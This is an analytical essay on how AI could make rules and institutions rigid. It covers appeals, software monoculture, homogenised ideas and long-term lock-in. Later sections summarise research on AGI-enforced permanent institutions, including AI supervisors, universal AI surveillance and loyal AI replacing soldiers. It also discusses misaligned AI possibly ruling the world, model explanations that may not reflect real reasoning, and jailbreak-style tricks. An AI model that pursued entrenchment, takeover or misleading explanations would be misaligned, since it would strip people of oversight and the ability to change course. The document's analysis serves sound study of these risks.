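Too many appeals could make rules harder to change, even if every appeal is honest. Writing an appeal used to take effort, which kept the number down. After the 2020 election, even without today's AI, activists sent Maricopa County, Arizona, so many public records requests that staff had to leave election work to answer them. An agency facing even more submissions might charge fees or demand complicated forms, which would hurt people with little money or time. It could also use AI to sort the appeals, but the sorting system would then determine whose complaints a person reads. Guzman Piedrahita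 and colleagues suggest asking citizens to vote on short statements instead, or choosing panels of citizens by lot, both of which are harder to overwhelm.

Three things can make an AI system's authority impossible to audit: its explanation of a decision may not match how it reached that decision, it can make far more decisions than anyone can review, and its developer may keep the relevant records secret. If an agency makes 10 million decisions a year and 1% are wrong, 100,000 people have grounds for appeal, and a tribunal that can hear 5,000 cases a year would need 20 years to hear them all. Robodebt suggests that one ruling on the rule itself can do more good than thousands of separate appeals, but a court can make that ruling only if it can find out what the rule is.

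Normative centralization extends the shift that Bovens and Zouridis described. The designers in their account worked for the Dutch government or under its instructions. A ministry that uses a general-purpose model also depends on choices the developer made for customers worldwide, such as which requests the model refuses. These choices are easy to miss because they come with the product. A ministry with enough staff and computing power can adjust the model or run an open-weight one. Developers can also ask the public to help write a model's principles, and experiments suggest that the resulting models are about as safe as others and less biased.

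Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues believe all seven threats are already visible to some degree. Their examples mostly show attempts to exploit weaknesses, such as fake calls in President Biden's voice that reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire in 2024. These attempts are a reason to prepare, but they are weak evidence that AI has already made a government less able to respond to its citizens.

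### Can language models make rules flexible again?

Much of the evidence about automated rules comes from fixed programs, and language models can do things these programs can't. Suppose a Dutch parent has no signed receipt because her childminder died. A form that requires the receipt will reject her. A language model could read her letter, find the payments in her bank statements and recommend that she keep her benefit. It could do this for every applicant, including those a hurried official would have ignored.

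Language models can also make old software cheaper to replace. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, reported in July 2026 that he had used AI to rewrite 535,496 lines of Bun's code for a different programming environment in 11 days, or almost 49,000 lines a day. If state agencies could have rewritten their software at even a tenth of that speed, their computers would have given Congress little reason to choose a flat unemployment supplement.

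Sumner had an interest in this result, since Bun belongs to Anthropic, which sells AI models. Bun was also a much easier case than a benefits system because its developers knew what it was supposed to do and had many automated tests to check whether the new version did it. In an old benefits system, staff may not know which features carry out the law and which are mistakes from the 1980s, and an exact copy would preserve both. AI could help by listing the old code's rules in plain language for lawyers to check, but someone would still have to decide what each rule ought to be.

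The law can still prevent software from making exceptions, even if the programming is easy. A language model could take account of a missing road sign, but Dutch law set the same fine whether or not the sign was there. German law lets an agency fully automate an administrative decision only if a statute permits it and the decision involves no discretion. That law would have to change before an agency could let a language model grant exceptions on its own.

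There are good reasons for such limits. A model that makes exceptions has the kind of power the old grants officials had, and it might treat two similar people differently. Applicants could learn which stories persuade it and use AI to write them. An official can explain an exception to a court under oath, but nobody can yet be sure that a model's stated reasons are its real ones. One compromise is to let the model recommend exceptions in the applicant's favour and require a person to approve any refusal, though this would save less money.

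Political obstacles can be even harder to overcome. The Australian government could have stopped averaging incomes under Robodebt at any time, and it needed no new technology when it finally did so in November 2019. The scheme had continued because it promised large savings and because ministers and senior officials didn't want to admit it was unlawful. Better software would not have changed either of these. With today's tools, a government could build a lawful replacement for a scheme like Robodebt much faster, but it could also build another unlawful scheme in a few days.

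## Whether shared models make ideas and decisions more alike

People who get an unfair decision from one organisation can often try another. A bank may lend to someone its rival refused, and an employer may see promise in an applicant nine others rejected. Trying again helps only if organisations make different mistakes. If they all rely on the same AI model, the second application will usually fail for the same reason as the first.

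Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a suitable candidate with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, all ten reject her about once in ten million cases (0.2 to the tenth power). If all ten use one system, they all reject her one time in five. The average candidate gets two wrongful rejections either way, but with independent employers nearly everyone gets some offers, whereas the shared system concentrates all the wrongful rejections on a fifth of the candidates. Real employers fall in between, since they read the same CVs and may have the same prejudices.

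Unusual organisations also depend on second chances. A worker-owned bakery rejected by one bank can still open if another will lend to it. If every bank used the same model, trained mostly on loans to conventional companies, and the model scored worker-owned firms as risky, few people could start one, even though the law would still allow it. This hypothetical case shows how relying on the same model could restrict a society's choices as well as an individual's.

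### Why more accurate software can make hiring worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared system can lower the average quality of decisions even if it makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can ask its own recruiter to rank the candidates or use a ranking from a software company. The recruiters judge independently, while the software gives both firms the same ranking, which is more accurate than either recruiter's. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest person on its list who is still available.

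If both firms use the software, the second firm to hire has to take the second name on the list. If the second firm uses its own recruiter instead, it gets that recruiter's first choice, unless the other firm has already hired that person. The recruiter's first choice can be better than the software's second choice, even if the software's list is slightly better overall.

These invented figures show the chance that a firm's new employee turns out well:

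| | If the firm hires first | If it hires second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use recruiters | 70% | 65% | 67.5% |
| It uses software, its rival a recruiter | 75% | 68% | 71.5% |
| It uses a recruiter, its rival software | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| Both firms use software | 75% | 58% | 66.5% |

A firm does better with the software whatever its rival does. But the two firms average 66.5% when both use it, compared with 67.5% when both keep their recruiters. Hila's consultants were in the same position, because each earned more by not checking their reports.

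The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one with three candidates, total quality falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average payoff falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing software makes no difference. If the software is accurate enough, everyone gains by using it.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, the people hired are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible choice of advice. They call this reassuring, although losing half would be a disaster for most firms. The guarantee also requires every source to be more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A system biased against some group can violate this condition, and if sources violate it badly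 enough, there is no limit to the loss. Both papers measure the total quality of the people hired, so the loss can be small even when every firm rejects a good candidate.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Employers could avoid sharing a system by buying from different suppliers, but this helps only if the suppliers' models differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same one of the three wrong answers 60% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the rate of agreement was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

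Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, customers choosing between suppliers will have less variety as the models improve. But some of the similarity may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and well-informed people might fall for the same ones.

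Kim and colleagues then used 20 models to score real CVs for real job descriptions. In one simulation, each of 20 employers interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all 20 had used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every employer would have interviewed the same people. If the employers had instead chosen applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% would have got none. Using different models helps a lot, but still leaves many more people without an interview than independent choices would. Some of the people without interviews were probably unsuited to the job.

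However, employers still have to fill their vacancies, which affects who benefits when they share a model. In another simulation, 30 employers each hired one of 60 applicants, so sharing a model couldn't reduce the number of jobs. It made the applicants who were hired more likely to get an employer they liked, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. People who applied to all 30 employers were about seven times as likely to find work as people who applied to one if employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely if employers shared a model. A shared model can therefore help people who don't have time to send dozens of applications.

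The employers did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model, because they missed more of the best applicants. They did best when they used the latest model from each of several companies, even though these models' mistakes were more alike than those of a random selection. This gives employers a good reason to prefer accurate models to varied ones, regardless of the effect on applicants whom every employer rejects. The latest models in the study dated from 2024, and its human ratings covered only 450 pairings of a CV with a job.

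### People who learn from models that learn from people

Shared models could also limit which arrangements people think of. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which developers train models on what people write and prefer, people form opinions partly by asking the models, and developers train the next models on what those people then write and prefer. People may then mistake a model's repetition of their own opinions for new evidence, and developers may train models on repetitions of earlier models' output as if they were new evidence too.

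Their mathematical model has N agents, one of them an AI adviser and the rest people, all estimating the same unknown quantity, such as the effect of a tax on employment. Everyone keeps taking measurements that are imperfect but right on average. The adviser also listens to each person, and each person listens to the adviser. Trust is the weight that one gives to the other's stated confidence, so trust of 1 takes it at face value and trust of 0.1 counts it at a tenth. If λ₁ is the adviser's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the adviser, the threshold is

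(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

With 100 people, one adviser, and trust of 0.1 each way, this comes to 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. Suppose each person starts with one unit of confidence. The adviser counts each person's unit at a tenth and ends up with 10 units. Each person then counts the adviser's 10 units at a tenth and gets one unit back, which they treat as new although nobody has learned anything. If trust were 0.2 each way, four units would come back to each person, and if it were 0.05, a quarter of a unit would.

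Below the threshold, the echoes fade and new measurements eventually lead the group to the truth. At the threshold, the group still reaches the truth but becomes overconfident. Above it, the echoes of the first few measurements grow faster than new measurements can correct them, and the group becomes certain of something false. As with Arthur's competing technologies, small early accidents decide the result.

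Chatbots have many millions of users, which makes this threshold look easier to cross than it may be. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the adviser averages everyone's opinions, its trust in each person is 1/(N − 1), and the group crosses the threshold only if λ₂ is greater than 1, meaning that people trust the adviser more than themselves. That is a much stronger assumption. The model also leaves out conversations between people, who might notice that they had all got their opinion from the same source.

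Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all running on GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model. The agents started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, for example on whether population decline would be good for young people. In each round they consulted an authority, running on the same model, that had summarised all their opinions. On all four topics the opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulation shows that such a loop can produce agreement, but the researchers told the agents to consult the authority and how much to trust it, and gave them no new evidence about the topic. Agents that all run on one model may also lean the same way to begin with.

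The test on real conversations used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 chats between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. If the hypothesis is right, the ideas in people's messages should become less varied, and the trend in variety should turn down when a new version, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one. For ideas related to morality, politics or religion, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned down at all three version changes in the data. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six of their measures fell after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant.

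Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why variety fell after the updates. A new version might be better at certain tasks and attract more questions about them. The chats also record what people typed into a chatbot, which may be very different from what they believe. Nor can the chats show whether any of those beliefs are false.

### Do all models give the same answers?

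Even without a loop, people will get similar suggestions if different models give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They scored the similarity of the answers by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Identical answers would score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success.

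Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that scores like these exaggerate the problem, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When they took pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical score was still 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% of pairs above 0.8, even with a setting meant to make answers more varied. So answers are more alike than they would be if they expressed different ideas, but by much less than a comparison with answers to unrelated requests suggests. Jiang and colleagues describe that comparison as a guide to the scale rather than a proper baseline.

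The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues gave a nearly identical request to 15 newer models, and 80% of the answers compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Judging whether models are more repetitive than people requires asking people the same thing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on a small scale but discarded the results because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett (2025) that compared the two on creative tasks and found models' answers much more similar to one another than people's were.

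Better instructions can make models' answers more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, one measure of variety more than tripled. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily have been chance. Much of the extra variety may therefore have been in the wording.

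### What happens to people's own ideas

Experiments with people find that AI can improve each person's ideas while making the group's ideas more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some writers could see up to five ideas from GPT-4, and readers rated their stories about 8% more novel than those of writers without AI. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another.

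Ideas can become much more alike when everybody asks a chatbot for help with the same narrow task. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) examines a task in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among people who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". None of the ideas from people working without ChatGPT overlapped.

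One small experiment suggests that using AI may make people's ideas more alike even after they stop. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), Liu and colleagues followed 61 students for a week and tested them again after a month. Students who had used ChatGPT for five days lost their advantage in creativity as soon as they had to work without it, but their ideas remained more alike. The study had too few students to rely on the result unless larger studies confirm it.

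Other studies find that AI use does not always reduce variety and can even increase it. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) had 38 people write essays with different kinds of help. Essays became more alike with InstructGPT, a model trained to give answers that people rate highly, but not with an earlier version of GPT-3 that lacked this training. The loss of variety came from the model's text, while the writers' own sentences stayed as varied as before. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, an experiment with more than 800 people in over 40 countries, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed people earlier participants' ideas mixed with AI ideas. Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied, although individual ideas were no more creative.

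These results can all be true because AI adds variety when it gives a group suggestions that nobody in it would have thought of, and reduces variety when it gives everyone the same suggestion. Which effect is stronger depends on the task, the instructions and what people would have done without AI. A writer with no one to ask, for example, is in a very different position from a team that already has twenty ideas.

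### From similar text to similar institutions

Even if shared models make people's writing more alike, institutions would become more alike only if people also adopted the models' suggestions as their own opinions, carried those opinions into parties, ministries and courts, and won enough support to act on them. The evidence is reasonably good only for the first of these steps. In an experiment with about 1,500 people, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) used a writing assistant that secretly favoured one side of a debate about social media, and users' stated opinions moved towards that side. None of these studies examined what a council, court or legislature later decided.

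Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think the main political effect of shared models will be on how people describe problems, more than on which side they take. If officials, journalists and campaigners all ask similar models about rising rents, they may all describe the problem as a shortage of houses, and nobody may ask who owns them. When a newspaper frames an issue badly, its rivals will probably object in public. Chatbot conversations are private, so the same framing can reach millions of people without anyone noticing the repetition. Companies that sell AI for scientific research have a good reason to make the AI's ideas more varied, but a government press office or a legal department usually prefers safe, conventional language.

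Institutions have also become more alike without AI. France introduced value added tax in 1954, and more than 170 countries now have one, partly because international lenders and advisers recommended it. Where countries' institutions still differ, the reason is rarely a lack of ideas. American politicians know that other countries have public health insurance, and Swedish landowners knew about railways during the decades they opposed them. Shared models are unlikely to have much effect on old disputes like these, in which every side already knows the alternatives.

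Shared models could matter more for new problems, where nobody knows yet what works and people learn by watching one another's experiments. Suppose 100 towns each have to decide who will own and run a new local AI service. Without advice from a model, each council considers the two options it happens to know about, and the councils consider 15 different options between them. With a model, each council considers five options, but they are the same five everywhere. Each council has more choice than before, but no council considers the other ten options. If the best option is among those ten, no town will try it, so other towns won't be able to see that it works and copy it.

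## How long an entrenched order could last

If every town makes the same poor choice, later councils can still correct it, because the people who made it eventually retire, die or change their minds. Dynasties, ruling parties and systems of property such as slavery have also ended because rulers died, soldiers and officials stopped obeying, crowds revolted, foreign armies invaded, or people gradually came to want something else. AI could weaken all of these causes of change, but in most cases that would take far more capable systems than anyone has today.

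### The death of rulers

Francisco Franco named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969, expecting him to preserve the dictatorship. Franco died in November 1975, and by the end of 1978 Spain had a democratic constitution, partly because the new king had helped dismantle the old system.

Spain was unusual. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. According to their Good Authority summary, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, the same regime was still in power a year later in 87% of cases, and five years later in 76%. When leaders left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%. Rulers who die in office tend to be those whose supporters had already decided to keep them, so the difference doesn't mean that a death strengthens a regime.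 But Kendall-Taylor and Frantz conclude in *When Dictators Die* that a death in office rarely creates an opening for change.

Curing ageing might therefore prolong a typical dictatorship only slightly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper about how long AI-run institutions could last, cites an estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing were cured. It also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both could be right, because a regime can survive its leader and still change its policies. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 38 years after Stalin's death, but his successors released more than a million prisoners within months.

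To prevent that kind of change, a ruler would need either medicine that stops ageing or an AI system that could govern as he would have. Today's chatbots can imitate a leader's speeches, but his generals would have no reason to obey one. A ruler who used AI to rule without a party or generals might even make his regime more likely to collapse when he died. In the study of 79 autocrats, 22% of highly personal dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of those with stronger institutions.

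### Soldiers, officials and crowds

On 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, an East German officer at a Berlin border crossing, faced a growing crowd and couldn't get clear orders. He let the people through, and the Berlin Wall was open. Revolt and defection often work together, as they did here. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean argue in *Going, going, gone?* that protest threatens leaders directly, because a country is harder to govern when people don't comply, and indirectly, because it makes members of the ruling group more likely to defect.

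Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than 10% in the decade before 2012. The share who fell to revolts tripled after the Cold War, from 4% to 12%. Democracy followed 45% of successful revolts and 10% of successful coups.

During the Arab uprisings of 2011, relatively professional armies in Egypt and Tunisia resisted calls for a brutal crackdown. In Syria, security forces recruited largely from Bashar al-Assad's clan fought for him and helped keep him in power for another thirteen years. But even loyalty that has survived a long civil war can disappear quickly, as it did in 2024, when Assad's army collapsed in less than two weeks.

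Evidence from China suggests that AI can already help police find protesters. AI could also reduce the number of people whose loyalty a ruler needs. A ruler who needs 100,000 soldiers must keep most of them reasonably content. If drones let 2,000 operators do the same work, he could hand-pick them and pay them lavishly. But each operator would then have more leverage, and 2,000 people who controlled all the weapons could overthrow him. To remove that danger, he would need machines that reliably obeyed him and could also command, repair and supply themselves. A mass refusal to work would still threaten the regime until machines could do nearly everything it needed.

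### Rivals and changing values

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only twelve years because other countries defeated it. AI could protect an entrenched order from rivals if the AI's owner gained a lead that nobody could close, if the main powers agreed not to attack one another, or if defence became much easier than attack. None of these conditions holds today. Open-weight models, for example, trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

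Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes how a temporary lead could become permanent. The first country or company to claim the solar system's resources might obtain a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun. It could then outgrow its rivals without fighting them. This would require much better AI and a space industry that doesn't exist.

Rival countries can also undermine an order just by being better places to live. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. A regime could use AI to censor news from abroad, but as long as people knew that better-run countries existed, some would want to copy them.

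Values can change even without a foreign example or a revolt. About two-thirds of Irish voters supported a constitutional ban on abortion in 1983, and about two-thirds voted to remove it in 2018. Some people had changed their minds, and many older voters had died. Today's chatbots can shift opinions, but keeping a society's values fixed for generations would require far more control over what children learn, or the ability to create new minds with values chosen in advance.

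### The arithmetic of duration

Suppose an entrenched order has the same probability, p, of being overturned every year. It lasts 1/p years on average, and its chance of surviving t years is (1 − p)^t.

| Yearly chance of being overturned | Average duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% | 0.005% |
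| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% | 37% |

Removing most of the dangers to an order is not enough to make it last thousands of years. Suppose the 1% annual risk in the first row consists of 0.7% from death, defection and revolt and 0.3% from everything else. If AI eliminated the risk from death, defection and revolt, the order would last 333 years on average but have only about a 5% chance of reaching 1,000. For an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep the combined annual risk from all causes below about one in 1.4 million.

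The assumption of a constant risk is convenient but may well be wrong. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) analysed the lifespans of hundreds of premodern states. The risk of a state ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, which let a few survive for much longer. According to Resilience, an earlier study of 42 empires had found a constant risk. Washington State University compares the result with human ageing, in which the risk of death doubles every six or seven years and never levels off enough for many people to live past 100.

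These figures are about states, and a social arrangement can outlive the state that adopted it. Chinese dynasties of the last two thousand years lasted about 300 years at most, yet emperors ruled China, with some interruptions, from 221 BC to 1912. For someone who objected to rule by emperors, most of the dynastic collapses in that period would not have ended the arrangement they opposed.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk that an order will end also changes the forecast of how long it will last. If yearly risks of 1% and 0.01% seem equally likely, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is the average of 0.004% and 90%, or about 45%. Averaging the two risks first gives about 0.5% a year, and a misleading survival chance of 0.6%. Even a modest chance that AI could make an order extremely stable therefore matters a great deal over long periods. Nobody has good evidence of how large that chance is.

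### How AI could preserve an institution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make an institution last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim that such an institution is technically feasible, but say much less about whether anyone would build one.

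To last, an institution first needs to preserve its goals. Judges applying a written constitution have to guess what its framers would have thought about new problems. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing an AI system, or possibly a copy of a human mind, that understands the goals well enough to judge new cases.

Digital error correction could keep that system intact. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of every digit and regularly restores any damaged copy to match the other two. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage between checks, the chance of losing two or more is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance of losing the majority is about 0.001%. Storing copies on different continents, and eventually on different planets, would protect the data from local disasters.

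A perfectly preserved AI system might still change its goals as it learns about the world. The paper suggests several ways to prevent this:

- For important decisions, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needed to know.
- Several copies would hear the evidence in different orders, in case the order affected their judgement.
- AI supervisors would check the work of systems that had spent longer learning, and test them in simulated emergencies.
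- If some idea kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could stop them from encountering it.

In the extreme case, an institution could halt all progress in philosophy and technology, so that its AI would rarely face a question its founders hadn't considered.

Loyal AI systems would also do all the work on which the institution's survival depended, so no strike or mutiny could bring it down. They could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons or a rival institution. According to the paper, even one AI watcher per person would probably be affordable, though far less monitoring might be enough.

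The plan depends on very demanding conditions. Developers would have to learn how to give AI systems goals that they reliably follow. The institution would also need uncontested military and economic dominance, for example because most of the world's powers had agreed to create it. Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident that information could be preserved and that a dominant institution could be defended. They are less certain about giving AI the right goals and keeping them stable. Leaving aside attacks by aliens, they still think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years.

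### MacAskill and persistent path-dependence

The philosopher William MacAskill uses this argument in his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Finnveden and colleagues ask what AGI would make possible, while MacAskill asks how likely events this century are to have effects that last for much of civilisation's future. He estimates that the expected variation in how good or bad the future could be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

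MacAskill prefers "path-dependence" to "lock-in" because a society might stay the same only because its rulers never want to change it, even though they easily could. He is also more interested in whether values persist than in whether a ruler or regime does. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might change many times, but which country had become dominant could still affect which values prevailed.

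He describes several ways values could persist without a single world government. People who lived indefinitely could keep their power and their opinions. Parents or rulers could choose the preferences of the next generation, and a population designed to support its ruler would need little surveillance. Two countries could have AI enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify what the other's AI would do. If defending a star system were much easier than attacking one, whoever settled it first might keep it indefinitely.

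A government doesn't need perfect control from the start to entrench itself. It could secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on, a process MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. Suppose the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one. The government then has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the chance stays at 10% in every period, the government will eventually fall, but it still has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which total 10,230 years.

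The result depends almost entirely on how quickly each period can be made longer or safer, and history gives little reason to expect steady improvement. In 2024, protests drove Sheikh Hasina from power in Bangladesh within weeks, after she had governed for fifteen years, won three more elections and jailed many opponents. MacAskill could reply that she didn't have AGI, but then his estimate of a third is a judgement about technology nobody has seen, and the essay doesn't show how he calculated it.

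### Why such an order might fail

Anyone who promises a tiny risk of failure has to account for faults that nobody has thought of. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, some NASA managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. An order meant to last a million years would need a far better safety record than the managers claimed, and its designers couldn't test it for that long beforehand. Karnofsky (2021) thinks AI could lead to societies that are stable for billions of years, but admits in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his argument for this is "pretty hand-wavy".

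Copies also offer little protection against a fault they all share. Three computers are unlikely to suffer the same random damage, but three copies of the same AI system will usually make the same mistake if they see the same evidence. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers that had all received it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction depends on errors being independent. Giving copies different information could help, but wouldn't remove a flaw in their original design. Cybersecurity is also the authors' main uncertainty about how much control an institution would need, because one attack might do more damage when a single institution controls so much.

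Rivals would also keep looking for weaknesses. An institution that protected its values by halting invention would be like Tokugawa Japan, safe only until a better-armed visitor arrived. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that the institution already dominates the world and can prevent rivals from forming. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to a single country that tries to freeze its own institutions than to a world government. It also applies before anyone is dominant, when extra safety checks might let a less cautious competitor get ahead.

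Present AI systems are not reliable enough for any of this. Finnveden and colleagues wrote that people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling one another. Developers still haven't solved this problem. In OpenAI's tests, for example, Astra didn't refuse every request designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. A dictator could hardly trust such a system with his army, because his enemies might trick it into disobeying him.

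That doesn't prove that they never will. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant institution could use slower, simpler systems and test them much more thoroughly than a company in a race can. They also warn that if AI gets more capable while the problem remains unsolved, AI systems with the wrong goals will probably end up ruling the world. That order could also last a very long time, even though no human ruler had chosen it.

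### Should a good arrangement be permanent?

France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802, and it lasted until 1848. An unbreakable ban would have spared two generations from slavery, so there is a strong case for making some arrangements very hard to change. Finnveden and colleagues add that a society may need some permanent rules to stop others from imposing worse ones.

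MacAskill notes that it might seem morally reckless to leave a good arrangement open to a later takeover by fascists, but fascists can use the same reasoning to protect fascism. In early 1861, the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving it the power to abolish slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it. If its supporters had succeeded and had also had AI that could enforce a constitution indefinitely, millions of Americans would have been kept in slavery by the same method that might have saved people in the French colonies.

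Even a good rule can contain a serious mistake. The amendment that abolished American slavery in 1865 made an exception for punishment for a crime. Southern states used this exception to lease prisoners, most of them Black, to mines and plantations. Making the amendment permanent would have protected the exception as well as the ban. MacAskill also suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who don't simply inherit their parents' views. If Irish voters in 1983 had been able to choose their children's values, the 2018 referendum would probably have gone the other way or never happened.

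One possible compromise is to make an institution resist all changes except those made through processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would protect elections from a coup, but it wouldn't protect a minority from a majority that voted to enslave it. A permanent ban on slavery would protect the minority, and it would be much less restrictive than a permanent constitution because it would rule out only one arrangement.

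Someone would still have to decide what counts as slavery. Most countries that ban it allow compulsory prison labour, and many have used conscription. The hardest case might be the AI systems that enforce a permanent ban, because they might themselves be slaves if they have interests of their own. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that constantly resetting and testing AI could be a moral catastrophe in that case.

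## How societies can keep or widen their choices

Very few governments could make an arrangement permanent. Their more immediate problem is using AI without losing the ability to change course later. Some critics think this is much easier than the argument about entrenchment suggests, because people can resist a technology, redirect it, or use it to run institutions that were unworkable before.

### How people push back

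In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual harm from AI leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He mainly criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a paper by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, which describes how smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Both papers include feedback that makes the harm worse, but none that would slow it down.

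Jedlička uses the social sciences to identify several kinds of missing feedback. People respond to what they believe is happening, as when a rumour of bankruptcy starts a run on a healthy bank. If the public blames AI for layoffs caused by bad management, it may demand limits on AI. People who feel that a freedom is being taken away often try to get it back. Countries also differ in their laws and welfare systems, so he expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China instead of disempowering everyone in the same way.

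He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of much more powerful AI changes how people develop, use or govern AI. This could happen before such AI exists. For example, if a forecast that AI will soon take over most work frightened enough voters, the political response could keep the forecast from coming true.

Political feedback can greatly change how many workers AI displaces. As an example with invented numbers, suppose AI displaces 100,000 workers in its first year. If protests and new laws cut the yearly number by 30% each year after that, the total never exceeds about 333,000. If displaced workers instead lose so much influence that the yearly number rises by 10% each year, the total after ten years is about 1.6 million.

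Jedlička is right that both kinds of feedback exist, but he doesn't show which is stronger. Resistance is likely to work best early on, because people still have leverage then. He accepts that the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. People who depend on AI companies for their living may also organise to defend those companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for new forms of governance, so it doesn't treat people as entirely passive.

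### AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to take decades. A new method first has to become a useful product, then people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. Each stage limits how fast AI can affect the economy, so a sudden improvement in AI models won't cause an equally sudden economic change.

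Safety is one of these limits. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Mistakes like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators often require them to be.

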